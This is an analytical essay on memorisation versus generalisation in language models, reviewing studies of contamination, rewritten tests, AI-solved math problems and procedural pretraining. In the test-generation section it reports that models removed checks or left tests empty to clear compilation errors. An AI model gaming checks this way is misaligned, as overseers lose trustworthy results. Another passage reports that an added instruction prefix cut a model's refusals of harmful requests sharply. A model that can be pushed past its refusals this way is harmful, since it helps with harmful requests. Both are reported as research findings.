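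Some of this decline may not be an error. If 50 documents state a fact, removing one changes almost nothing, so each document's influence is small. But Yu and colleagues found a flaw in the standard calculation. The gradient for a token predicted with probability p contains the factor 1 − p. Once the model predicts "v2" with probability 0.99, the factor is 0.01, and the token that states the fact adds little to the document's score. Using a loss whose gradient lacks this factor, and scoring each document only by its most influential tokens, raised the share of right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

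This makes the missing answers in Ruis and colleagues' study weaker evidence against retrieval, because the study used EK-FAC with the standard loss. A capable model predicts the 21 in "3 × 7 = 21" with near certainty, so documents containing that line would get low scores even if the model had memorised the product. But the flaw also affects well-known facts, and it doesn't explain why the same documents helped with many slope questions.

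In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions by training small models with and without the sentences that showed a grammatical pattern or linked the two halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They then took the items that only the full model had learned and checked whether influence functions pointed to the sentences the other model had not seen. For one pattern, found in sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences were among those left out. For facts, the best result was 35%.

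In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two halves, and 19% mentioned both. This may partly reflect how the model learns facts. It had learned about 660 of the facts that Wikipedia supported well, and it lost only 261 of them when Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences linking the two halves, along with many that mentioned just one. So the model doesn't always recall a fact by looking up a sentence, and may instead combine weak associations, much as it combines heuristics in arithmetic.

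The rankings are still informative. In *DATE-LM* (2025), influence-based methods beat text search at finding the sources of facts once the researchers had removed the overlap in wording, and retraining without the top documents changed the model's answers most. But *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the most influential examples so far need not be the best ones to train on next. For example, a page explaining slopes may help early in training but be useless once the model calculates them reliably.

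### How much a model can store

A model's storage capacity limits how much of its performance can come from memorised examples. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training small models on random sequences, which contain no rule to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. They calculated how many fewer bits they needed to encode the data with the trained model than without it. As they added sequences, the total saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

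At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is enough for about 41 million of the random sequences. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 234 billion passages of 64 tokens. Ordinary text is easier to compress than random tokens, so the model could store more than 41 million passages, but far fewer than 234 billion.

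A model therefore can't store a complete lookup table of its training data. But 3.6 gigabytes can hold many common questions and answers, and heuristics stored in the same space could cover even more, because one rule applies to many examples. The size limit is weak evidence about which of these a model uses.

The exact number depends on the set-up. An earlier estimate, which Morris and colleagues cite, was about 2 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits for small models memorising random labels. The largest model in the random-sequence experiment had about 20 million parameters, so applying the result to models with billions assumes the trend continues.

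Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text from which they had removed all repeats. When the training set was large enough, the models could complete passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen. So a model that reproduces a passage may be predicting it well without having stored it.

### The same problem in different words

Ordinary training data is full of repeats, many of them in different words. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients that a document and its translation produce. In weak models, the gradients mostly reflected surface features such as the language, but in stronger models the two texts pushed the weights in increasingly similar directions. Different wordings of the same content therefore act more like repeats of a single example as models get stronger.

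This matters for targeted synthetic data, which often consists of many variations on a limited set of problems. Kazdan and colleagues estimate the effective number of examples as

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K),

where n is the number of examples, K is the number of distinct underlying problems and ρ measures how similar the gradients of two versions of one problem are, from 0 to 1. Suppose a developer writes a million accounting exercises based on 10,000 underlying problems. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 91,000 independent exercises. For a stronger model with a ρ of 0.5, they are worth only about 20,000. The formula assumes that different problems have nothing in common, so it describes redundancy and can't predict transfer.

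Kazdan and colleagues also measured how close each document in a corpus is to its nearest neighbour. In very large corpora, near-duplicates were much more common than the trend in smaller samples predicted. The same happened in a fully synthetic corpus at about a tenth of the size. Their training experiments used exact repeats because the models within their budget were too small to recognise paraphrases. The harm that semantic duplicates do to a large model is therefore still an estimate.

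Repeated problems also cause trouble when they are test items. Developers usually decontaminate their data by removing documents that share a string of words with a test. *K2-Horizon*, for example, looks for matching runs of eight tokens. It reports matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset it lists, but says that its scan can't find paraphrased or translated items. Researchers can avoid the problem by writing new tests, but most published scores come from old ones.

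### Searching Olmo 3's training data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's public training data for duplicates that string matching misses. They covered all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total.

They first used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For each test problem, they took candidates from the 0.1% of training texts with the most similar embeddings. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each candidate was a semantic duplicate, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro to check the pairs Flash had flagged. The embedding step alone would not have been enough, because even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, only 60–85% were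 duplicates.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. Spiesberger and colleagues applied published decontamination filters to the duplicates they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5%. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

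It is easy to see why. One MBPP problem asks for a Python function that computes the volume of a sphere, and the matching training text is a function in C that shares almost no wording with it. (The C function is actually wrong, because 4/3 rounds down to 1 in C, but the judge compared only the tasks.)

The 76% figure depends on a broad definition of "duplicate". Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs they classified, and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements differed and only the algorithm was shared. In one MBPP problem, the task is to find how far the 0s can outnumber the 1s in any part of a binary string. In its "duplicate", the task is to find the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into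 the second, but noticing this takes some insight. By the definitions used here, a model that solves such a problem is generalising to a limited extent.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates, including 30% of the CodeForces cases where the training problem was more general than the test problem. But a problem counts as contaminated if even one of its candidates is judged a duplicate, so occasional false positives could inflate the rates. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated candidates, a problem with 100 of them would have a 63% chance of appearing to have a duplicate. The second check should prevent many of these errors. They hardly affect the rate for MBPP, because most of its problems have many duplicates.

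The search also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of about half of the test problems in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

### Training on half a test

To see how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each test in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions. The researchers then tested the model on the original problems from both halves and on a control test from a related area.

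They used MBPP, ZebraLogic and the murder mysteries from MuSR, in which the model reads a long story and picks one of two suspects. The semantic duplicates of a mystery told a new story but kept the logic that identifies the murderer. Some also changed the clues about the innocent suspect. The control tests were HumanEval (Chen and colleagues' programming problems) for MBPP, the science questions of ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and the detective stories of TrueDetective for MuSR.

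The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The transfer ratio compares the control test with the unseen half and appears only where the unseen half improved by more than 5 points.

| Test and starting score | Training material | Seen half | Unseen half | Control test | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, 66.0% | exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 | −0.03 |
| MuSR | semantic duplicates with new clues | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 | 0.07 |
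| ZebraLogic, 36.9% | exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 | −0.09 |
| ZebraLogic | paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 | – |
| ZebraLogic | reordered, reworded and moved to new topics | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 | – |
| MBPP, 46.4% | exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 | – |
| MBPP | semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 | 1.6 |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on mysteries it had not trained on as on those it had. Memorising individual answers can't explain this. The model's score on the control test barely changed, so Spiesberger and colleagues call the pattern shallow generalisation.

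The evidence that the gain didn't spread further is much weaker than the evidence for the gain itself. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective before training, and random guessing scores about 24%. A test this hard could easily miss a modest improvement. TrueDetective is also small. If we treat the scores before and after training as independent, the 1.5-point change is compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 11, so the true transfer ratio could be as high as 0.5. ARC-Challenge is weak evidence for a different reason. It consists of science questions, and there is little reason to expect logic puzzles to help with those.

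HumanEval is the only control test that closely matches its target, and the only one that improved. It gained 11.7 points, more than MBPP did. That is 1.6 times the 7.2-point gain on the unseen half of MBPP, but the ratio is very uncertain because the 7.2-point gain is only about one and a half standard errors. Still, this result is closer to broad transfer within programming than to shallow generalisation. Exact copies of MBPP problems did not improve HumanEval scores. The semantic duplicates included several wordings and several programs for each problem, which may explain why they did.

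Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate training texts whose embeddings were closest to those of the test items. Accuracy barely changed on MuSR (between −0.7 and +2.6 points) and MBPP (+2.4), and fell by 14 points on ZebraLogic. They conclude that duplication causes the gains and that a similar topic is not enough. For MuSR, however, even the closest texts weren't very similar. The search had found nothing resembling a MuSR mystery in the data it covered, so this comparison can't show how training on new mysteries with different solutions would affect accuracy.

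The unseen half is better evidence on that question. The training data contained no duplicates of these mysteries, only others of the same type, and the gain was just as large, so the model probably learned how to approach this type of puzzle. It may have learned much of that from its teacher. Students of Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 92% on MuSR, reached about 86%, while students of GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84%, reached about 82%.

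### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Training only on duplicates is an extreme case, so Spiesberger and colleagues used MBPP to estimate a realistic rate. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were semantic duplicates, which gives about 4 duplicates of each test problem per 10,000 training examples. They applied the same rate to MuSR because they had found no natural duplicates of it.

They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples. In a second run, they replaced 500 of these with semantic duplicates, four for each mystery in one half of MuSR. In a third, they used exact copies of the mysteries instead. The table shows accuracy on the unseen half after ten passes through the data. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

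| Model | Ordinary examples only | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points in all three models. The Olmo result is the least secure, because the duplicates made no difference on the unseen half after five passes, and part of the later gap came from the model without duplicates getting worse. The two Qwen models already showed a gain after five passes.

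Qwen3.5's results also show that memorisation and generalisation can occur together. When trained with exact copies, it scored 100% on the mysteries it had trained on, so it had probably memorised them. It also scored almost 12 points higher on new mysteries than the model trained without copies.

The rate is realistic for each test item but may not be for the whole dataset. Because the researchers duplicated 125 mysteries at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples. Short Python exercises might well make up that much of a real dataset, but a rare type of puzzle would not. The result therefore applies best to tests that resemble common training material.

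The same experiment is a success for a developer who wants better scores on murder mysteries, since 500 targeted examples were enough to improve performance on new ones. There is less evidence of improvement on other detective stories. On TrueDetective, Olmo 3 stayed near chance, while Qwen3 improved modestly.

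## Tests on rewritten problems and on problems absent from the training data

Searching for duplicates only works when the training data is public. A tester who can't see the data can change a familiar problem in ways that shouldn't matter to anyone who knows how to solve it, or choose a problem whose answer could not have been in the data. A model that depends on memorised answers should do badly on both kinds of problem.

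A model can fail a rewritten problem even if it wasn't recalling answers to the original, because the change may have made the problem harder or the model may lack a fact that the tester took for granted. Success on new problems may still come from heuristics.

### Rewritten school problems

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple rewrote problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics questions. Models tended to score lower when only the numbers changed, and much lower when the problem included an irrelevant clause. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. A heuristic of using every number in the problem can explain this mistake, but recall of a stored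 answer can't.

In 2024, Hugh Zhang and co-workers at Scale AI wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored clearly lower on these, which suggests they had partly memorised the originals, but the strongest models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave models letter puzzles based on a shuffled alphabet. The models did much worse than with the normal alphabet. People still did well, so added difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the models' lower scores.

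These results are now mainly of historical interest. Leading models prove new theorems, so they are very unlikely to be weak at school mathematics in general, though a model that is strong on average can still get a problem wrong when it contains an irrelevant clause.

### Familiar grammar with the wrong meaning

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a less obvious surface cue, the grammatical pattern of a sentence. A model answered "France" when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?"

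For their main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples covering 17 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or the country a place is in. Each kind of fact had its own sentence template. The researchers then changed the words but kept the template, or moved a fact into a template that belonged to another kind of fact. The table shows how often the largest model (13 billion parameters) answered correctly. The examples illustrate each type of change and are not the test sentences.

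| Change to the wording | Example | Usual template | Another fact's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Where is Paris located? | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with new grammar | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84% | 50% |

Antonyms made almost no difference, so the model's answers depended little on what those words meant. But random words reduced accuracy to 13%, so the nonsense question about Paris is not typical.

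However, Shaib and colleagues deliberately used vague sentences, such as one in which a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" a country. This made the template the main clue to which fact the sentence was about. A person who had studied these sentences would also rely on the template, and might well be puzzled by a city's name in a template for music genres. The experiment shows that models can learn to rely on templates, but not that they rely on them over meaning when the meaning is clear.

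Shaib and colleagues also looked for the problem in existing models, using tasks such as deciding whether a message is positive or negative. When they replaced words with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% on templates classed as familiar and 36% on the others. But they classed a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. A model that fails on one wording will often fail on a close copy, so any sensitivity to wording could produce this gap. The researchers also couldn't confirm that GPT-4o had trained on these tasks, and they tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

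An added instruction also changed how often a model refused harmful requests. OLMo-2-7B refused 40% of 1,000 such requests, but only 2.5% when the researchers put an instruction from a set of reasoning exercises before each one. When they replaced words in the instruction with synonyms and kept its grammar, the model still refused 36%, so the exact words seem to matter more than the grammatical template.

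### Public code and private code

In *LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation*, Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein (2026) asked four models from 2025 to write tests for two database programs, LevelDB and SAP HANA. LevelDB is open source, so its code and existing tests were almost certainly in the training data. SAP HANA is a commercial product whose code is private.

The researchers measured the quality of the tests by introducing small bugs into each program, such as an altered comparison, and calculating the share that the tests caught, called the mutation score. In some runs on SAP HANA, the models also received dependency files, which show what other parts of the program provide.

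| Model | LevelDB | SAP HANA | SAP HANA with dependency files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 10.3% | 25.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% | 6.4% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 100% | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 2.4% | 10.6% |

Bekmyradov and colleagues attribute the difference to memorisation. One LevelDB test that a model wrote has the same name and nearly the same structure as the human original, but it puts one file in a list and expects to find one, whereas the human test uses two.

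GPT-5's tests ran 83% of LevelDB's lines, compared with 74% for the full set of human tests. Some of its tests therefore reached code that the human tests did not, which copying can't explain. The mutation scores are harder to interpret. The human tests scored 52.8%, while Qwen3-Coder's scored 100% despite running 63% of the lines. A test can't catch a bug in a line it never runs, so the bugs that counted towards this score must all have been in the lines that Qwen3-Coder's tests ran.

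Some of the difference also came from missing facts. Adding dependency files to the prompt had little effect on LevelDB, but on SAP HANA it more than doubled GPT-5's mutation score and raised the share of lines its tests ran from 46% to 61%. A reduced set of human tests ran 67% of lines. A programmer new to SAP HANA would also have to look up which functions exist. The models had probably memorised such details for LevelDB, but GPT-5 could make good use of SAP HANA's when they were in the prompt.

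SAP HANA was also the harder target. The one component the researchers tested has 70,678 lines of code, compared with 21,207 for LevelDB, and they ran each set-up only twice. A newly written program of LevelDB's size would be a fairer comparison.

The models did take one clear shortcut. When a test failed to compile, the researchers returned the error message, up to ten times. On SAP HANA, the models increasingly responded by removing checks or leaving tests empty, a heuristic that fixed the compilation errors but made the tests useless for finding bugs. The feedback covered only compilation, however, so the models might have behaved differently if it had also listed the bugs they missed.

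### A model trained on text from before 1931

Researchers can also keep examples of a skill out of the training data by using only text older than the skill. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same architecture, trained on web pages using the same amount of computation.

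Talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The two models perform similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. Poor transcription probably explains some of the remaining gap. Models that the team trained on ordinary machine-read scans of old texts achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The comparison with the twin therefore controls for size and computation, but not for the quality of the text.

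Levine and colleagues then used HumanEval to test whether models that had never seen a computer program could learn Python from examples in the prompt, measuring pass@100. Models trained on old text improved slowly with scale but scored far below the modern ones. Their correct solutions were all either simple one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example.

In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, so that "a" becomes "f" and "x" becomes "c". The task was to write the function that decodes it. Talkie solved it by copying the code and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that copies examples and occasionally changes a symbol would also sometimes find this solution in 100 attempts. The result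 would be more convincing if talkie produced the minus sign clearly more often than other one-character changes. Ciphers and inverse operations are also much older than 1931, so perhaps only the notation was new to talkie.

Some later text got past the team's filter. Talkie can give details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, so its training data may also include some code. There probably wasn't much, given how badly Talkie programs, but even a little could have helped when the solutions are this short.

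In May 2026 the developer ricdomolm released *talkie-1930-coder*, a version fine-tuned on 100,000 records of software agents at work. It fixed an average of 4.5% of 446 real software bugs. ricdomolm's *talkie-web-coder*, the modern twin with the same fine-tuning, fixed 5.8%. The difference is about six bugs, which is smaller than the variation of seven or eight bugs between runs of the same model.

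This suggests that text from before 1931 prepared the model for this training almost as well as web pages did, although after so many examples it is no longer a test of a model that has never seen code. Both scores are so low that they might hide a larger difference. The comparison also lacks a model with no pretraining, which would show how much either kind of text helped.

### Problems that nobody had solved

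The solution to an open problem can't be in the training data. In October 2026 OpenAI published papers on 372 open mathematical problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%.

One of these results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region near the edge that gets narrower higher up the strip. OpenAI's model proved that none of the relevant zeros has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so the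 proof excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with the help of Claude models. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a four-page announcement and a formal proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A model could not have memorised the proof, although it could easily have memorised that most mathematicians believed the hypothesis.

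Alpöge may have supplied some of the important ideas, so this proof alone doesn't show what the models can do without help. A clearer example is the solution of the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* counts this solution among the significant contributions that AI systems have made autonomously.

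Solving a less famous problem is less reliable evidence of generalisation, because the model might be repeating a forgotten paper. This is much less likely for problems that many mathematicians are watching. For example, a website lists Paul Erdős's hundreds of problems as open or solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that 111 of them changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but that people had solved some of these years earlier.

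djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, therefore offers a useful count, because it ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four, so AI probably accounts for most of the increase.

### Whether the proofs only recombine known techniques

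A sceptic can accept these results and reply that the models are only combining techniques from their training data. *The Infinite Monkeys Aren’t Random Anymore*, from Washington University in St. Louis, makes a moderate version of this point. It argues that some open problems can be solved by chaining existing methods, while others are less suited to this approach.

There are good examples of recombination. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an OpenAI result in August, the first example of a non-sofic group (an infinite structure that no finite one can approximate), bridged the gap between two earlier papers. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio argues that recent papers by humans had already made progress on the problem. Even the proof about the zeta function, which contains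 a new technique for sifting numbers, presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

Recombining known techniques is still generalisation, because the solution was new and the model had to work out which techniques would fit. If it knew 1,000 techniques, there would be about 166 million ways to choose three of them, before deciding how to apply any. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result in the October release took between 1 million and 20 million tokens, so the model couldn't have written even one token about each combination and must have been very good at judging which ones to try.

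Much human mathematics works the same way. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer cites a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and use them again and again. One of Sauer's own is to replace a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. OpenAI's model used this trick to solve two problems that Sauer considers as different as problems can be, and Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative". We would normally conclude that a person who did this understood the trick.

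Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, wants to give human authors credit only for what standard AI tools can't reproduce. Guo's list includes choosing the problem, finding a decisive reformulation, creating concepts and organising a theory. These are reasonable criteria for going beyond recombination, though finding a reformulation may just be applying a known trick in an unexpected place. Most human papers would probably fail the stricter criteria, because most use existing concepts to answer questions others have already asked.

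AI's record on these criteria is less clear. In August some mathematicians told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI had not opened significant new areas of theory. The October results weaken that objection somewhat. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who calls the zeta result "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) credits all the papers with clever new ideas in *The Mathocalypse*, and expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas could use them elsewhere. If they do, that would be better evidence of new concepts than the number of problems solved.

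Counting solved problems also leaves out the work of setting them up. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) calls one of his best theorems "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. The hard part was finding the right definitions, which someone has already done for any problem on a list.

The figures don't support the suggestion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which may need more searching than insight. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder finds that counterexamples make up about a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade.

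None of this rules out a bag of heuristics about which techniques suit which problems. A model could try the most promising techniques and discard the attempts that fail. The model OpenAI tested solved or partly solved only about 9% of the problems it was given, which is equally consistent with this explanation and with a more general ability applied to very hard problems. But Lean rejects a proof with any mistake, so Alpöge and the models must have found and corrected their errors, an ability that the studies of short sums could not test. Legal arguments and business plans have no equivalent of Lean, so these proofs are much weaker evidence that the same models would do as well on new problems in law or business.

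## Short training on abstract patterns before language

To find out which part of a model's training lets it solve a problem, researchers can change the training and measure what improves, since the solution alone doesn't show this. In the cleanest experiments, they add procedural data that contains no words or facts, such as strings of brackets or grids of changing digits. If the model then learns English faster or answers questions about films better, either a more general ability has carried over or the added data has made the model easier to train.

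### Three stages and a fair comparison

The model trains first on abstract data, then on ordinary text or code, and in some studies finally on examples of the task the researchers are studying. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the name for the first stage, which others call pre-pretraining. This stage is often 2% of the training or less. Before the model moves on to text, researchers usually discard the layers that translate tokens into numbers and back, because the symbols in the abstract data have no counterpart in English. The parts they keep are mostly the attention layers and MLPs.

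As in any test of transfer, the comparison model should train for as long, so its opening stage uses an equal amount of ordinary text. Careful studies also match the amount of computation, which can differ even when token counts are equal, because predicting one of a few hundred bracket types takes less computation than predicting one of 50,000 pieces of words.

Adding abstract data to all the available text may improve a model, even if spending the same computation on more text, or on repeating the same text, would improve it more.

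### Grids that follow a hidden rule

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the states of its neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network computes each cell's next state. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used 12 × 12 grids with a digit from 0 to 9 in each cell. For every sequence, they filled a grid at random and gave a tiny network random weights, which they never trained. The network reads the 3 × 3 block around a cell and picks the cell's next digit. Applying it repeatedly to every cell produces a series of grids. Some series freeze and others look like noise. The researchers kept only the series that gzip, a common compression program, could not shrink to half their size, which removed the most repetitive ones.

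Each grid is split into 36 blocks of 2 × 2 cells, and each block becomes one token, numbered according to its four digits. A block with the digits 3, 1, 4 and 1 becomes 3 + 10 + 400 + 1,000 = 1,413, and there are 10,000 possible blocks. With a marker at each end of every grid, a 2,048-token sequence fits 53 grids. Each sequence follows a new rule, so the model can predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones.

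Lee and colleagues trained models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of grids, and then on text or code. They measured the effect mainly with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 14 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. On web text, a model with 1.6 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 13.82 after training on grids and 14.66 without them, a reduction of 5.7%. The reduction was 5% on mathematical text and 4% on code. Models trained without grids needed up to 1.6 times as many tokens to reach their final perplexity as models trained on grids first needed to match it.

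Lee and colleagues summarise the gain as up to 6%, but how it changed with model size depended on the dataset. On one collection of educational web pages, the gain grew from 4% at 1.6 billion parameters to 6% at 3 billion. On another collection of web text, it fell from 8.6% for the best model with 400 million parameters to 5.8% at 3 billion.

Extra training alone doesn't explain these gains. A model that spent the opening stage on the same amount of web text reached a perplexity of 14.69, no better than one with no opening stage. Even 1.6 billion tokens of text helped less than the grids. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to text, however, because Lee and colleagues restarted the training schedule between the stages. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* that such a restart harms a model that trains on text throughout.

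The gains on reasoning tests were less consistent. The table shows the share of problems that the 1.6-billion-parameter model solved. BigBench-Lite, as used here, is a mixture of 11 tasks, including logic puzzles and questions about strange stories.

| Test | Attempts | No opening stage | Educational text first | Grids first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 3.8% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| GSM8K | 32 | 36.6% | 35.5% | 37.9% |
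| BigBench-Lite | 1 | 15.4% | 12.7% | 15.0% |
| BigBench-Lite | 4 | 25.9% | 33.5% | 36.5% |
| HumanEval | 1 | 6.8% | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| HumanEval | 32 | 13.9% | 12.8% | 13.8% |

The GSM8K gain is statistically significant but small. On BigBench-Lite, the grids gave no gain with one attempt and a gain of almost 11 points with four. The model that started with educational text gained nearly 8 points with four attempts, so only 3 points seem specific to the grids. Lucky guesses on the multiple-choice tasks may contribute to the gain, though Lee and colleagues adjust the scores for guessing. On HumanEval, the grids made no significant difference compared with no opening stage. On MBPP, the other set of programming exercises, they raised the share solved within 32 attempts from 17.0% to 21.5%.

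To find out which layers mattered, Lee and colleagues reset parts of the network to random values after the grid stage. Resetting the attention layers did the most harm. On web text, the model did better when they reset the MLPs than when they kept them, perhaps because the MLPs had stored details of the grids that interfered.

The attention layers had also developed many induction heads. When a sequence contains A B and later another A, an induction head attends to the B, which lets the model copy a pattern that has appeared only once. Grid-trained models had 22 times as many as untrained ones. But the researchers counted them before any language training, and models also develop induction heads when they train on text, so the count doesn't show that grid training made a lasting difference.

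### Stacks, queues and chains of questions

*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler exercise. A stack is a memory in which "push" puts a symbol on top and "pop" removes the top one, as with a pile of plates. In a queue, "pop" instead removes the symbol that was added earliest. Here are the same five operations on both.

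| Operation | Stack (top on the right) | Queue (front on the left) |
|---|---|---|
| push A | A | A |
| push B | A B | A B |
| pop | A | B |
| push C | A C | B C |
| push D | A C D | B C D |

After the last operation, the model has to list the stack from top to bottom, so the right answer is D, C, A. The real exercises had 128 operations, and only the final list counted towards the training loss.

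The researchers trained models with 135 million and 360 million parameters on these exercises before training them on text. The exercises contained about 1% as many tokens as the text. They then fine-tuned the models on questions that require several facts. For example, to say where the director of a film was born, a model must first identify the director. Each question came with the passages containing the necessary facts.

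The researchers scored the models' short answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. If the reference is "New York" and the model writes "New York City", two-thirds of the model's words are correct and it has included all the reference words. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two shares, which here is 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, or 80 points.

The stack exercises raised the smaller model's scores on three similar tests: by 3.9 points on MuSiQue (from 38.1 to 42.0), 2.2 on HotpotQA and 0.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. However, the model predicted ordinary text no better than one trained without the exercises. With the exercises, the larger model improved on MuSiQue and HotpotQA but not on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and it predicted ordinary text slightly worse.

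The gains came on chained questions, in which each step needs the answer to the previous one. Questions that combine independent facts, such as which of two directors was born first, showed no consistent gain. An artificial test supported this pattern. The model saw ten symbols linked in a loop, with the links in random order, and had to name the symbol up to four steps after a given one. For example, if the links include a → b, b → c and c → d, the symbol three steps after a is d. After training on the stack exercises and then on language, a small model learned to do this almost perfectly, while a model trained only on language still failed at four steps.

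Queue exercises did not help, although they used the same sequences of operations and led to similar losses on text. On the natural-language questions, models that began with queues did worse than those with no exercises at all. Shinnick and colleagues don't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that queues allow a shortcut. A queue ends up with the most recently pushed symbols in their original order, however the pushes and pops alternate. In the example there are four pushes and one pop, so the answer is the last three symbols. A model can therefore count the operations and copy the symbols from the end of the list. With a stack, it has to match each pop with a particular push, which is more like finding the right link in a chain. This would explain why queues don't help, but not why they made results on the questions worse.

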